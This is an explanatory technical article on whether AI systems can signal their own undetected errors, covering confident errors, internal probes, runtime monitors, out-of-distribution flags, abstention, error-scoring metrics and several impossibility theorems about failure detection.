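# Can an AI system signal failures it cannot itself detect?

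## What it means to signal a failure without detecting it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. If its developers trained it only on photographs of cats and dogs, it has to label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, possibly with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The network learns features that separate cats from dogs, so it confidently labels an airplane "dog" if the airplane happens to share some of the dog features, however little it resembles a dog otherwise. The confidence score therefore does not warn the user that the photograph shows neither animal.

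A *confident error* is a wrong output that a model produces with high confidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a language model that, as a medical assistant, confidently states the wrong drug interaction. The usual precaution is to double-check low-confidence outputs, which misses confident errors. Better calibration, meaning closer agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, does not remove the problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 98% confidence, about 20 are wrong, and they have the same stated confidence as the correct ones.

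A separate program could still compare the airplane picture with the training photographs and mark it as unfamiliar, without judging whether "dog" is the right label. A *signal*, in this sense, is anything the system emits that lets someone or something outside the model tell likely errors from correct outputs. The system can emit one even when the model cannot detect its own failure.

### What the model holds and what it shows

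A model can give a wrong answer in three different situations. In the mildest, the model is uncertain and its output shows it. A language model that lacks a fact tends to spread its probability over many possible next words, and that spread (its entropy) is easy to measure. Gorbett and Jana call this failure ignorance. A confidence threshold catches much of it using only the model's own uncertainty.

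In other cases the model has information about its error that its output leaves out. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give an extreme example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) 1,200 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion followed from some premises, YES or NO. The model answered YES every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually one that reversed its meaning.

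The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from the model's internal activations which conclusions were valid, and tested it on logical structures absent from its training. It reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. Because the model said YES to every conclusion, its errors were exactly the invalid ones, so the same AUROC measures how well the probe separates the model's errors from its correct answers.

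Most of this information was also present in the logits, the raw scores a language model computes for every candidate word before it emits one. The margin between the logits for YES and NO ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. It tended to be smaller for invalid conclusions but never fell below zero, the point at which the answer flips to NO. Moving that cut-off, a single number fitted on other problems, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues call this miscalibration and distinguish it from concealment, where a probe can rank the cases but the logits cannot. Only concealment requires access to the inside of the model, and here it accounted for only 0.08 of AUROC in the small model and about 0.01 in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The probe also picked up more than logical validity. It still scored 0.82 with the premises deleted, presumably because many of the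 false conclusions were implausible on their face.

Probes of a model's internal activations have a larger advantage over methods that use only its output distribution when the model has absorbed a popular mistake. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on *TruthfulQA*, a question set built around common misconceptions, while output-only methods scored between 0.44 and 0.64. The two approaches were about level on three ordinary question sets.

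*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a medical test. A 7-billion-parameter model read 400 patient cases and caught 65 of the 144 that involved a hazard. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. That figure probably overstates how well the probe detects hazards, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished cases written for the study from real messages would score about 0.83.

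Finally, the model may hold no information about the error. Villuri and colleagues also described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the same small model whether the ant ended at a stated position. On paths of four to six moves, the logit margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance. The model had not worked out the answer, so it held no information that either method could use.

Factual errors can have the same character. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The name and the city occur together so often in training text that the model recalls the link much as it recalls a true fact. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how far the model's prediction shifted. A large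 shift meant that the answer relied on a learned association. Detection methods distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without such an association. Association errors were the minority, 1,406 against 7,381 in one model, but they were concentrated among well-known subjects, which may well be the ones people ask about most.

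"No information" about an error means none that a particular method could find. If a linear probe scores 0.58, a more powerful probe might still score higher. For some errors, though, one can prove that the representation contains no information about them.

These failures need different remedies. Miscalibration can be corrected with one number, which someone has to set from labelled examples or a known base rate. Detecting concealment requires access to the activations, and usually labelled examples to train the probe. If the model has no information about its error, that information has to come from elsewhere, such as a second model. Gorbett and Jana had a second language model read the first model's answers and measured the probability it assigned to them. On *MMLU*, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with a mean AUROC of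 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The method fails when the two models have the same gap in knowledge.

### The model and the system around it

Whether an AI system can signal failures it cannot "itself" detect depends on whether "itself" means the model or the whole system. The model is the trained network with its inputs, activations and outputs. The system may also include programs that check the inputs, other models, people who review cases, and records of how earlier cases turned out. A nurse can notice an error that the network cannot detect, and a hospital can find one by comparing last year's diagnoses with later biopsies, though too late to help those patients.

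*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, sorts designs by how closely the component that rejects a case is tied to the component that predicts. A separate rejector examines the input before the model does and shares no information with it, so it can be added to any model but generally detects only unfamiliar inputs. A dependent rejector uses the model's output or confidence, and is only as reliable as that confidence. In an integrated design, developers train the model to give "reject" as one of its answers. Dependent and integrated designs can both miss a confident error because they rely on the same computation that produced it.

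A similar division exists in safety engineering. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, work with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and they distinguish monitors by what they watch:

- A monitor of operating conditions checks whether the aircraft is in circumstances the designers planned for, such as permitted weather and position. It passes any failure that happens within them.
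- A monitor for unfamiliar inputs compares the image with the training data. It passes errors on ordinary-looking images.
- A monitor of the model's scope looks in its internal states or outputs for evidence that this particular network is about to fail. This is the most direct target, and the boundary of the failing region is unknown in advance.

Whether a system signals a failure depends as much on what the outside reader can access as on what the system contains. Most people who use a language model receive only text. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that this interface discards the token probabilities and activations that could help separate grounded answers from fabricated ones. A developer with access to that data can therefore get a signal that a customer using the same model can't.

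### Four kinds of signal

An **OOD flag** marks an input as out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data, such as a new scanner or a class absent from training. The method scores each input and raises the flag when the score crosses a threshold. Often another program receives the flag and stops the process or passes the case to an operator. Whoever acts on the flag has to know that an unfamiliar input and a wrong output are different things. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss errors on familiar ones and reject unfamiliar ones that the model handles correctly. They brightened test photographs step by step, and when the pictures had visibly changed, the classifier was still right 80% of the time, down from 94%. Many flags also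 don't measure unfamiliarity directly. Li and colleagues note that some measure whether the network's features lie far from those it produced in training, and others whether the network is unsure which known label to assign. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs; a feature-distance flag separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

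An **attribution** assigns each part of the input a share of responsibility for the output, typically as a heat map over an image or highlighted words in a text. The person reading it must already know which parts should matter. A radiologist who sees that a pneumonia diagnosis relied on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray can tell that something is wrong. But if the map highlights the lung, it may look the same whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Basu and colleagues cite an argument by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that explanations computed after the fact do not reliably indicate when a medical model is wrong.

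**Abstention** means the system declines to answer or hands the case to a person. Hendrickx and colleagues separate two grounds for it: ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of its inputs, and novelty, where the input is too unlike the training data. Abstention is the easiest signal to read because the reader only has to notice that no answer came. Someone must then be able to handle the case, and someone must decide beforehand how much risk justifies a refusal. Training a model to refuse works only as far as the model can tell the cases it should refuse from the others. Cheang and colleagues got refusals on 82% of errors that had no learned association behind them, but on only 33% of errors that did.

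**Feature-level monitoring** examines a model's activations while it runs. It can use a probe or a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that separates activations into many features, some of which people can match to recognisable concepts. The developer, or an automatic monitor the developer has built, normally reads the output. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and interpreting a feature requires some evidence of what it represents. A probe is therefore a mixed case, because the activations belong to the model but the knowledge of which patterns accompany errors comes from outside it.

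### Scoring a signal

As a made-up example, suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A signal flags 100 outputs, including 30 of the wrong ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct | 70 | 880 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of errors that the signal flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Specificity* is the share of correct outputs that it does not flag, here 880 of 950, or 92.6%, which makes the false-alarm rate 7.4%. *Precision* is the share of flags that mark a real error, here 30 of 100, or 30%. The *missed-error rate* is the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong, here 20 of 900, or 2.2%.

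Without any signal, the error rate is 5%, and placing 100 flags at random would leave it at about 5% in the unflagged outputs. This signal more than halves the risk in the outputs a user would accept unchecked, but it also misses 40% of all errors. A vendor could cite only the first result and a critic only the second, and both would be accurate.

If the system withholds the flagged outputs, its *coverage* is the share of cases it still answers, here 90%. Its *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers, which equals the missed-error rate of 2.2% because the flagged outputs are the ones withheld. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) adds a *generalized risk*, which divides the 20 undetected errors by all 1,000 cases and gives 2.0%. Selective risk is the relevant measure for a patient who already has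 an accepted result, while a hospital can use generalized risk to estimate how often an arriving case will end in an unnoticed error.

All these numbers change with the threshold for raising a flag. Lowering it catches more errors but adds false alarms. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct output. It can mislead because it leaves out how often the model errs. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a warning method that alters the classifier may make it less accurate yet raise AUROC, because some of the new errors are easy to detect.

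A study can score a signal by whether it flags unfamiliar inputs or by whether it flags actual errors. Only the second score measures what a user wants to know, which is whether the classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier that separates apes from bears is shown an ape of a breed missing from its training data. A flag on this picture is a success under the first score, but a false alarm under the second if the classifier says "ape".

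### When failures are rare

Precision depends on how common errors are, and the dependence is steep. Write π for the share of outputs that are wrong:

precision = (π × sensitivity) / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

A much better signal than the one above, with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, would still produce mostly false alarms on a system that errs once in 1,000 outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, there would be 100 errors, and the signal would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 correct outputs, so fewer than one flag in eleven would mark a real error. Reviewers who find nothing wrong ten times in a row may stop looking carefully.

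Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect with real data. Their detector scanned stock-futures prices for jumps that should mark official economic announcements, and they could check every detection against the official dates. On the US central bank's own meeting calendar, where every candidate was a real announcement, none of the detections was false. On a second set of dates, where 82% of candidates were real, 9% of detections were false. On a third, where about 10% of candidates were real, 82% of detections were false. Someone who had validated the detector on the first two sets would have expected a precision of 0.955 on the third and got 0.183. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) makes the same calculation for detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, a combination of several detectors has a precision of 0.13, while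 one detector with far fewer false alarms reaches 0.57.

Low precision is tolerable when checking takes little effort and a missed error would be disastrous. In other cases, it can make a signal worse than having none. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied alarms for robot arms in simulation, where they could rewind a task to any saved moment and try a different response. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, but stopping a good one wastes a reset and a fresh attempt. In their model of these savings and losses, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would waste more than it saved if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. This limit falls roughly in proportion to the failure rate. With a real monitor that they had tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate, the average completed task took more resources than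 with no monitor. The available response matters too. In one setting, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a moment from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success, and this rose to 34 when the robot could also try a scripted recovery move.

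## What can be proved about signalling unknown errors

A better score or threshold helps only if the evidence behind the score differs between right and wrong outputs. Sometimes the evidence is the same for both, and a short argument shows that no signal computed from it can then tell them apart.

### Inputs that share a representation

If a warning signal depends only on a network's representation h(x) of an input x, it can be written as g(h(x)) for some function g. Two inputs with the same representation, h(x₁) = h(x₂), then get the same signal whatever g is, even if the model's answer is right for one and wrong for the other. Making g larger or training it on more data cannot distinguish them. Adding randomness does not help either, because both inputs still have the same probability of being flagged.

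Suppose a model has the same representation for 100 inputs and gives them all the same answer, which is right for 90 of them. If the model is calibrated, it reports 90% confidence on every input. This matches its accuracy on the group but doesn't help find the ten errors. A signal computed from the representation can flag all 100 inputs, which catches the ten errors but adds 90 false alarms, or flag none, which misses all ten errors, or 10% of the inputs. If it flags some at random, about 10% of the flagged inputs will be errors, the same as among the rest. Within this group, the signal's AUROC is 0.5.

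Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build the same point into their definition of calibration. Under this definition, a model is calibrated if its inputs can be sorted into groups, however coarse, so that the probability it gives an answer equals that answer's average true probability within the group. A model may report a 50% chance of heads because a coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish coins biased toward heads from coins equally biased toward tails. It is calibrated in both cases, but there is more to learn only in the second.

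The argument is valid but narrow. It covers only signals computed from h, and two inputs with the same h may still differ in their raw pixels, which a separate program could detect. It also requires the representations to be identical. In a network with thousands of continuous features, they will more often be close but not identical, and how close has to be measured. The argument applies fully when the distinguishing information never entered the system, for example because no sensor recorded it.

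### The ambulance and the white car

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving agent trained in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. In *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, an account of the work from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), the car also lacks the sensors to distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. It should pull over for the ambulance and keep driving beside the white car, but both produce the same internal state, so it does the same thing in both cases, and further practice in the simulator cannot change that.

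A person in the driver's seat can tell an ambulance from a large white car, but the agent represents both as the same situation. The person does nothing as the agent passes many large white cars, then takes the wheel when an ambulance comes. The agent's record now contains contradictory labels for that situation. This contradiction signals the failure, and it exists only because the person has information that the agent lacks.

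Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a *blind spot* as a state of the agent in which its chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that produce that state. One "unacceptable" label therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, provided the person was judging the agent's own action, but no number of "acceptable" labels can prove that it isn't, because the next vehicle that looks the same to the agent may be an ambulance. A majority vote would wrongly count a state as safe if the agent acted correctly nine times out of ten. The researchers instead estimated, from all the states together, how often a blind spot gets an "acceptable" label, and weighted the labels accordingly. They then trained a classifier to predict blind spots in states without labels, which assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent does represent, such as a vehicle's size.

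They tested the method in two simple video games with a simulated overseer. In one, the agent had to catch falling fruit, but its representation left out whether the fruit was good or bad. When trained on labels from randomly chosen states, the classifier identified blind spots in unlabelled states with an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of 0.99. The score fell to 0.46 when the labels came from an overseer who corrected the agent as it played, which is how feedback would arrive on a road. In the other game, the average reward was −319 for an agent that never asked for help and 13 for one that always asked. An agent that asked only in predicted blind spots did so 21% of the time and averaged −147, about halfway between the two.

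The resulting flag still marks the whole group, so an agent that has learned about this blind spot would ask for help beside every large white vehicle.

### Paired answers

Flagging a group of inputs requires some sign that the group is mixed, but a reported probability of 90% could describe two different cases. The answer might be right for 90 of 100 inputs and wrong for the other ten. Or, for every input, experts might give this answer nine times in ten and another acceptable answer otherwise. Johnson and colleagues proved that a model can distinguish these cases if its developers train it on pairs of independent answers to the same question.

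The model learns to predict one expert's answer, and then a second expert's answer given the first. If its prediction already matches how experts answer this particular question, seeing the first answer doesn't help it predict the second, because the experts answered independently. If the model treats different questions as the same, the first answer helps identify which kind of question this is, and a well-trained model will use that information to predict the second. Johnson and colleagues call this cheating, by analogy with a student who looks at a neighbour's paper only when unsure.

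Coins make the arithmetic simple. Suppose a model cannot distinguish coins that land heads 90% of the time from equally common coins that land heads 10% of the time. It predicts heads with probability 0.5. Two tosses of the same coin both come up heads with probability ½ × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.41, so after one head the calibrated prediction for another is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. For fair coins it would stay at 0.5. The measure of cheating is

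V = p(y) × [p(y given y) − p(y)]

where p(y) is the model's probability for an answer y, and p(y given y) is its probability for the same answer once an expert has given it. Here V = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. That is exactly the squared distance between the stated 50% and the true 90% or 10%. The theorem guarantees this match, on average over each group, for any model that is calibrated on pairs. Once the model is in use, it no longer needs a second expert. It scores its own answer twice, the second time as if an expert had just given it.

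The ratio p(y) / p(y given y) serves as a confidence score. If a model answers only when this ratio is above 0.95, at most 5% of its answers will be ones no expert would have given, again assuming calibration on pairs.

In one experiment, models predicted how more than 50 people had divided their labels for each of a set of small, sometimes ambiguous photographs. The best paired model estimated its own average squared error at 0.054, and the true figure was 0.052. When the researchers made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture, the model's estimate rose to 0.153 and its true error to 0.150. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks estimated its error from how much its members disagreed. Because all eight had missed the same things, its estimate was 0.014 on both tasks, while its true error rose from 0.053 to 0.148.

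A small language model trained on true statements about the digits of π gave similar results. For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, its confidence ratio for "Sure, that's six" was 0.25. Across 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was mostly at or just below the theorem's limit. But the model was not perfectly calibrated, and a few malformed answers got ratios of about 10,000, above the theoretical maximum of 1.

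Pairs of answers add information only where acceptable answers vary. If every question has exactly one right answer in one wording, the second expert only repeats the first, so p(y given y) equals 1 and the ratio is just the model's ordinary confidence, which would be 0.9 for the 100 inputs above. "True" also means what the experts would say, so an error they share counts as correct. The guarantee applies to groups of inputs that the model cannot tell apart, so the method can show that a group is mixed but cannot identify which member is wrong.

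### Learning what is unfamiliar from familiar examples

Most systems have no paired answers. A flag for unfamiliar inputs is usually built from the training data alone, all of which is familiar. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending a 2022 conference paper) examines when an algorithm can learn such a flag. It calls out-of-distribution (OOD) detection *learnable* over a set of situations if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, performs closer and closer to the best classifier available to it as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set. Each situation consists of a familiar source, an unfamiliar source and the proportion in which they mix.

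If the set contains every possible situation, OOD detection is not learnable, because OOD inputs can overlap with ordinary ones. Suppose that some scans of a new lung disease look just like scans of an ordinary pneumonia in the training data. The best classifier accepts such scans as pneumonia if the new disease is rare and rejects them if it is common. The training data are the same in both situations, so the algorithm produces the same classifier and falls well short of the best in at least one of them.

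Fang and colleagues also prove that learning to detect inputs from an unfamiliar source can be impossible even when that source never produces the same input as the familiar one. This holds if the available classifiers have limited capacity (a finite VC dimension, in learning theory), if every input is rejected by at least one of them, and if there is no limit to how many inputs they can accept. Limited capacity normally makes ordinary classification learnable. It is not enough here, roughly because an unfamiliar source can produce inputs in any gap between the training examples, and the examples do not show which gaps the classifier should reject.

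The positive results come from restricting the situations. For standard fully connected networks, when familiar and unfamiliar sources don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, since each pixel takes finitely many values, but there are so many possible images that a guarantee about ever-growing training sets is of little use for a real one. A more useful result covers the usual case of a few fixed training datasets, where detection is learnable if and only if a single classifier can be close to the best both on the familiar data and at rejecting every unfamiliar source that might occur with it. This can hold when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training set in both subject and style, but it fails for a new disease that resembles an old one.

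Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. The proofs support this conclusion, but they do not show that a given detector fails on a given hospital's scans.

### Estimating the error rate after a shift

A hospital might want to know only how often its model is now wrong, rather than which cases it gets wrong. It has labelled data from the past and unlabelled data from the present. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even unlimited data of both kinds is not enough. The hospital can work out the present accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if its data and assumptions determine how inputs now relate to correct labels. Anyone who knew that relation could also construct the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the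 best model.

Made-up numbers show why. A model calls a patient sick if the scan has a shadow. In the old data half the patients were sick, 90% of the sick had a shadow and so did 30% of the healthy, which gave an error rate of 20%. This year only 360 of 1,000 patients have a shadow. At least two explanations fit:

| | The disease became rarer | The mix of scans changed |
|---|---|---|
| What stayed the same | How often sick and healthy people have shadows | How likely a patient with a given scan is to be sick |
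| Sick patients | 100 | 350 |
| Healthy patients with a shadow (false alarms) | 270 | 90 |
| Sick patients without a shadow (missed) | 10 | 80 |
| Error rate | 28% | 17% |

The scans, the model's outputs and its confidences are identical in both columns. Statisticians call the rarer-disease case *label shift* and the changed-mix case *covariate shift*. If the hospital knows which one it faces, it can reweight the old data and calculate the error rate, but Garg and colleagues show that no method can be right in both cases. A few new labels would help the hospital tell them apart. If it followed up 20 patients with shadows, it would expect to find about 15 healthy ones if the disease had become rarer and about 5 if only the mix had changed.

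The same paper also proposes a method for estimating the error rate on new cases. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate, then uses the share of new cases below that threshold as the estimate. Across a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The shifts in those benchmarks happened to be ones in which confidence falls along with accuracy. The proof guarantees that the method fails for some other shifts, and a user cannot tell from unlabelled data alone which kind has occurred.

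### Learning what is false from true examples

Training text for language models raises a similar difficulty, since it consists mostly of things people meant as true, and false statements are seldom marked as false. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies this difficulty as a game. The game starts with a known list of "languages", each a set of statements that would be true if the world were a certain way. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, as the truth, and also picks G, the set of everything the language model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. At each step the adversary shows the detector one true statement, in any order, but every true statement must eventually appear. The detector can check whether particular statements belong to G or to any language on the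 list. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some step onward.

In the paper's example, the statements are whole numbers and language i consists of the multiples of i. If the true statements are the even numbers, a model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, but one that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because 3 is odd. Karbasi and colleagues present this list of languages as one on which no detector can succeed, but this appears to be a mistake, since the list meets their own condition for success. The smallest number shown so far will eventually equal i, which identifies the true language.

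A different list does defeat every detector. It contains the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the set of all whole numbers. The model outputs every whole number, so it hallucinates unless the true set is the full set. The adversary shows 1, 2, 3 and continues upward until the detector answers "no hallucination", which it must eventually do to be right if the true set is the full set. Suppose the last number shown was 50. The adversary repeats the numbers up to 50 until the detector switches to "hallucination", which it must do to be right if the true set stops at 50. Then the adversary moves on to 51, and the cycle begins again. The detector never settles on an answer, because true examples cannot show where the true set ends.

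The main theorem is that a detector exists for a list of languages exactly when some method can eventually identify the true language from true examples alone. A method that identifies the true language can detect hallucinations by comparing the model's outputs with it. Conversely, a working detector makes identification possible. Languages that lack some true statement drop out once that statement appears. Languages that contain every true statement and some false ones never drop out this way, but the detector, given such a language as if it were a model's output, will eventually report a hallucination. The first language on the list to survive both tests is the true one. Few lists allow identification, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which ones do.

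The result reverses if the adversary must show every statement, true and false, with a correct label. A detector then exists for every list. It checks whether any statement labelled false is among the model's outputs, and if the model hallucinates, such a statement eventually appears.

Karbasi and colleagues see this result as an explanation of why human feedback has been so useful in training language models. The proof supports that explanation less than it appears to, because its detector recognises a false statement only after an expert has labelled that very statement. A practical detector, such as a probe trained on labelled errors, has to generalize to statements nobody has labelled, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

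The negative result also has limits. The game has no prompts, so it doesn't cover whether an answer fits its question. The adversary may choose the worst possible order of examples, although Karbasi and colleagues state that the results carry over to randomly drawn ones. Success means being right eventually, however long that takes. The verdict applies to the model's whole output, so one false statement among billions makes it a hallucinating model, but a user wants to know about the answer they are reading.

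Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, raise a related objection to a different theorem, which says that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. They accept the theorem but prove that the probability of a hallucination can still be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would notice. Their result is about making errors rather than detecting them, but it shows that an all-or-nothing result may reveal little about ordinary use. Karbasi and colleagues themselves list as an open problem whether a detector could establish that the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

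### Heat maps that fit opposite models

There is also an impossibility result for attribution methods, although in this case the model contains the missing information. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for some baseline, such as an all-black image. It is *linear* if, whenever the output is a sum of separate terms for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own term. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

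Suppose one term in an X-ray model's score depends on the brightness of a hospital tag. The term is 0 both when the tag is black and at the tag's brightness in this image, but it rises to 0.4 if the tag becomes slightly lighter or darker. A complete and linear attribution method assigns the tag the difference between the term's value in this image and its value at the black baseline, which is 0 − 0 = 0. The heat map therefore leaves the tag blank, even though a small change in the tag's brightness would raise the score by 0.4.

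Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any behaviour one might want to test. Take any attribution value and any way the output might respond to small changes in a feature. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks are, it contains a model with both. A test that reads only the attribution therefore cannot guarantee better than

sensitivity + specificity = 1

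which a coin toss also achieves. This covers the question of whether a model is sensitive to a watermark, and also whether raising a loan applicant's income would help or hurt.

The guarantee is for the worst case over all models in the class, and the models people actually train might be better behaved. The researchers tested this with ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. However, the image tests treated single pixels as features, while a radiologist looks at whole regions of a heat map, so these experiments do not show how well regions would do.

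*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. In that case, equally good models can rely on different features, so a hospital that retrains its model might get a different explanation for the same patient even though the new model is no less accurate.

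Direct testing avoids the problem for a single input by changing the feature, running the model again and checking whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark with over 90% probability and no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For very small changes, the gradient alone is enough. Neither approach requires new labels, but someone still has to know that a watermark should not matter.

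### What makes the impossible cases possible

Each of these proofs describes two situations that provide the signal with the same evidence but require different verdicts, such as an ambulance and a white car, or a rarer disease and a changed mix of scans. A larger model or a better score cannot distinguish them without further information, and the information needed differs from case to case.

| Question | Not enough | Enough | What it reveals |
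|---|---|---|---|
| Which of several inputs with one representation is wrong? | Anything computed from that representation | A second view that records the difference | The individual error |
| Is the model lumping different inputs together? (Johnson and colleagues) | One answer per question | Two independent answers per question in training | A mixed group, not the wrong member |
| Is this input unfamiliar? (Fang and colleagues) | Familiar examples | Limits on what unfamiliar inputs can be like | Novelty, not error |
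| How often is the model wrong after a shift? (Garg and colleagues) | Old labels and new unlabelled inputs | An assumption about the shift, or new labels | An overall rate |
| Does the model ever output a falsehood? (Karbasi and colleagues) | True statements | Statements labelled false | A verdict on the whole output |
| Does the output depend on this feature? (Bilodeau and colleagues) | A SHAP or Integrated Gradients value | Repeated runs with the feature changed | Reliance on a feature, not error |

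Only the second view identifies individual errors, which someone needs to know about before acting on an output. Assumptions take the least effort but are the hardest to check, because data that cannot settle the question are also consistent with a wrong assumption. Labels can be checked, but they take expert time and often arrive after the harm is done.

A second view must be able to distinguish cases that the model cannot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest a person or a complementary sensor, and a second model can also work if it does not have the same blind spot. Lidar measures shape but not colour, so it might distinguish an ambulance from a white car but could not distinguish a red light from a green one.

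## Benchmark tests of flags for unfamiliar inputs

Most flags for unfamiliar inputs rely only on the outputs or features of the same network that makes the prediction. Fang and colleagues proved that no flag can work in every situation, but one may still work well on the inputs that a particular system receives. Researchers use benchmarks to estimate how well.

In a typical benchmark, a researcher trains a classifier on one collection of images, often ImageNet-1K with its 1,000 classes, and uses other collections as unfamiliar inputs. *Far-OOD* collections differ from the training images in both subject and style, such as close-ups of fabric. *Near-OOD* collections resemble the training images, such as photographs of animal species missing from the 1,000 classes. The AUROC measures how well a flag separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, rather than errors from correct outputs. Many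 studies also report the FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar images pass. A flag that does no better than chance has an FPR95 of 95%.

### Computing the main flags

A classifier turns an image x into a list of features e(x), and the features into a logit f_c(x) for each class c. The oldest flag converts the logits into probabilities and takes the largest, the *maximum softmax probability*:

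s(x) = max_c [ exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) ]

A low value raises the flag. It means that the network is unsure which of its known labels to assign.

The *energy score* leaves out the division:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(f_c(x))

A high energy score raises the flag and means that no known class has strong support in absolute terms. Suppose a network gives one image logits of 10 for cat and 5 for dog, and another image 3 and −2. The softmax probability of "cat" is 99.3% for both, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energy is −10.0 for the first image and −3.0 for the second, so the second is more suspicious by energy score but not by softmax probability.

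The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the features. From the training images, a program computes the mean features μ_c of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that normally varies little. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 units adds 9 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.09 when it is 10. A large distance means the features are unlike those of any training class.

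For *ensemble disagreement*, a developer trains several networks on the same data and compares their probabilities p, using the entropy H as the measure of spread:

disagreement = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

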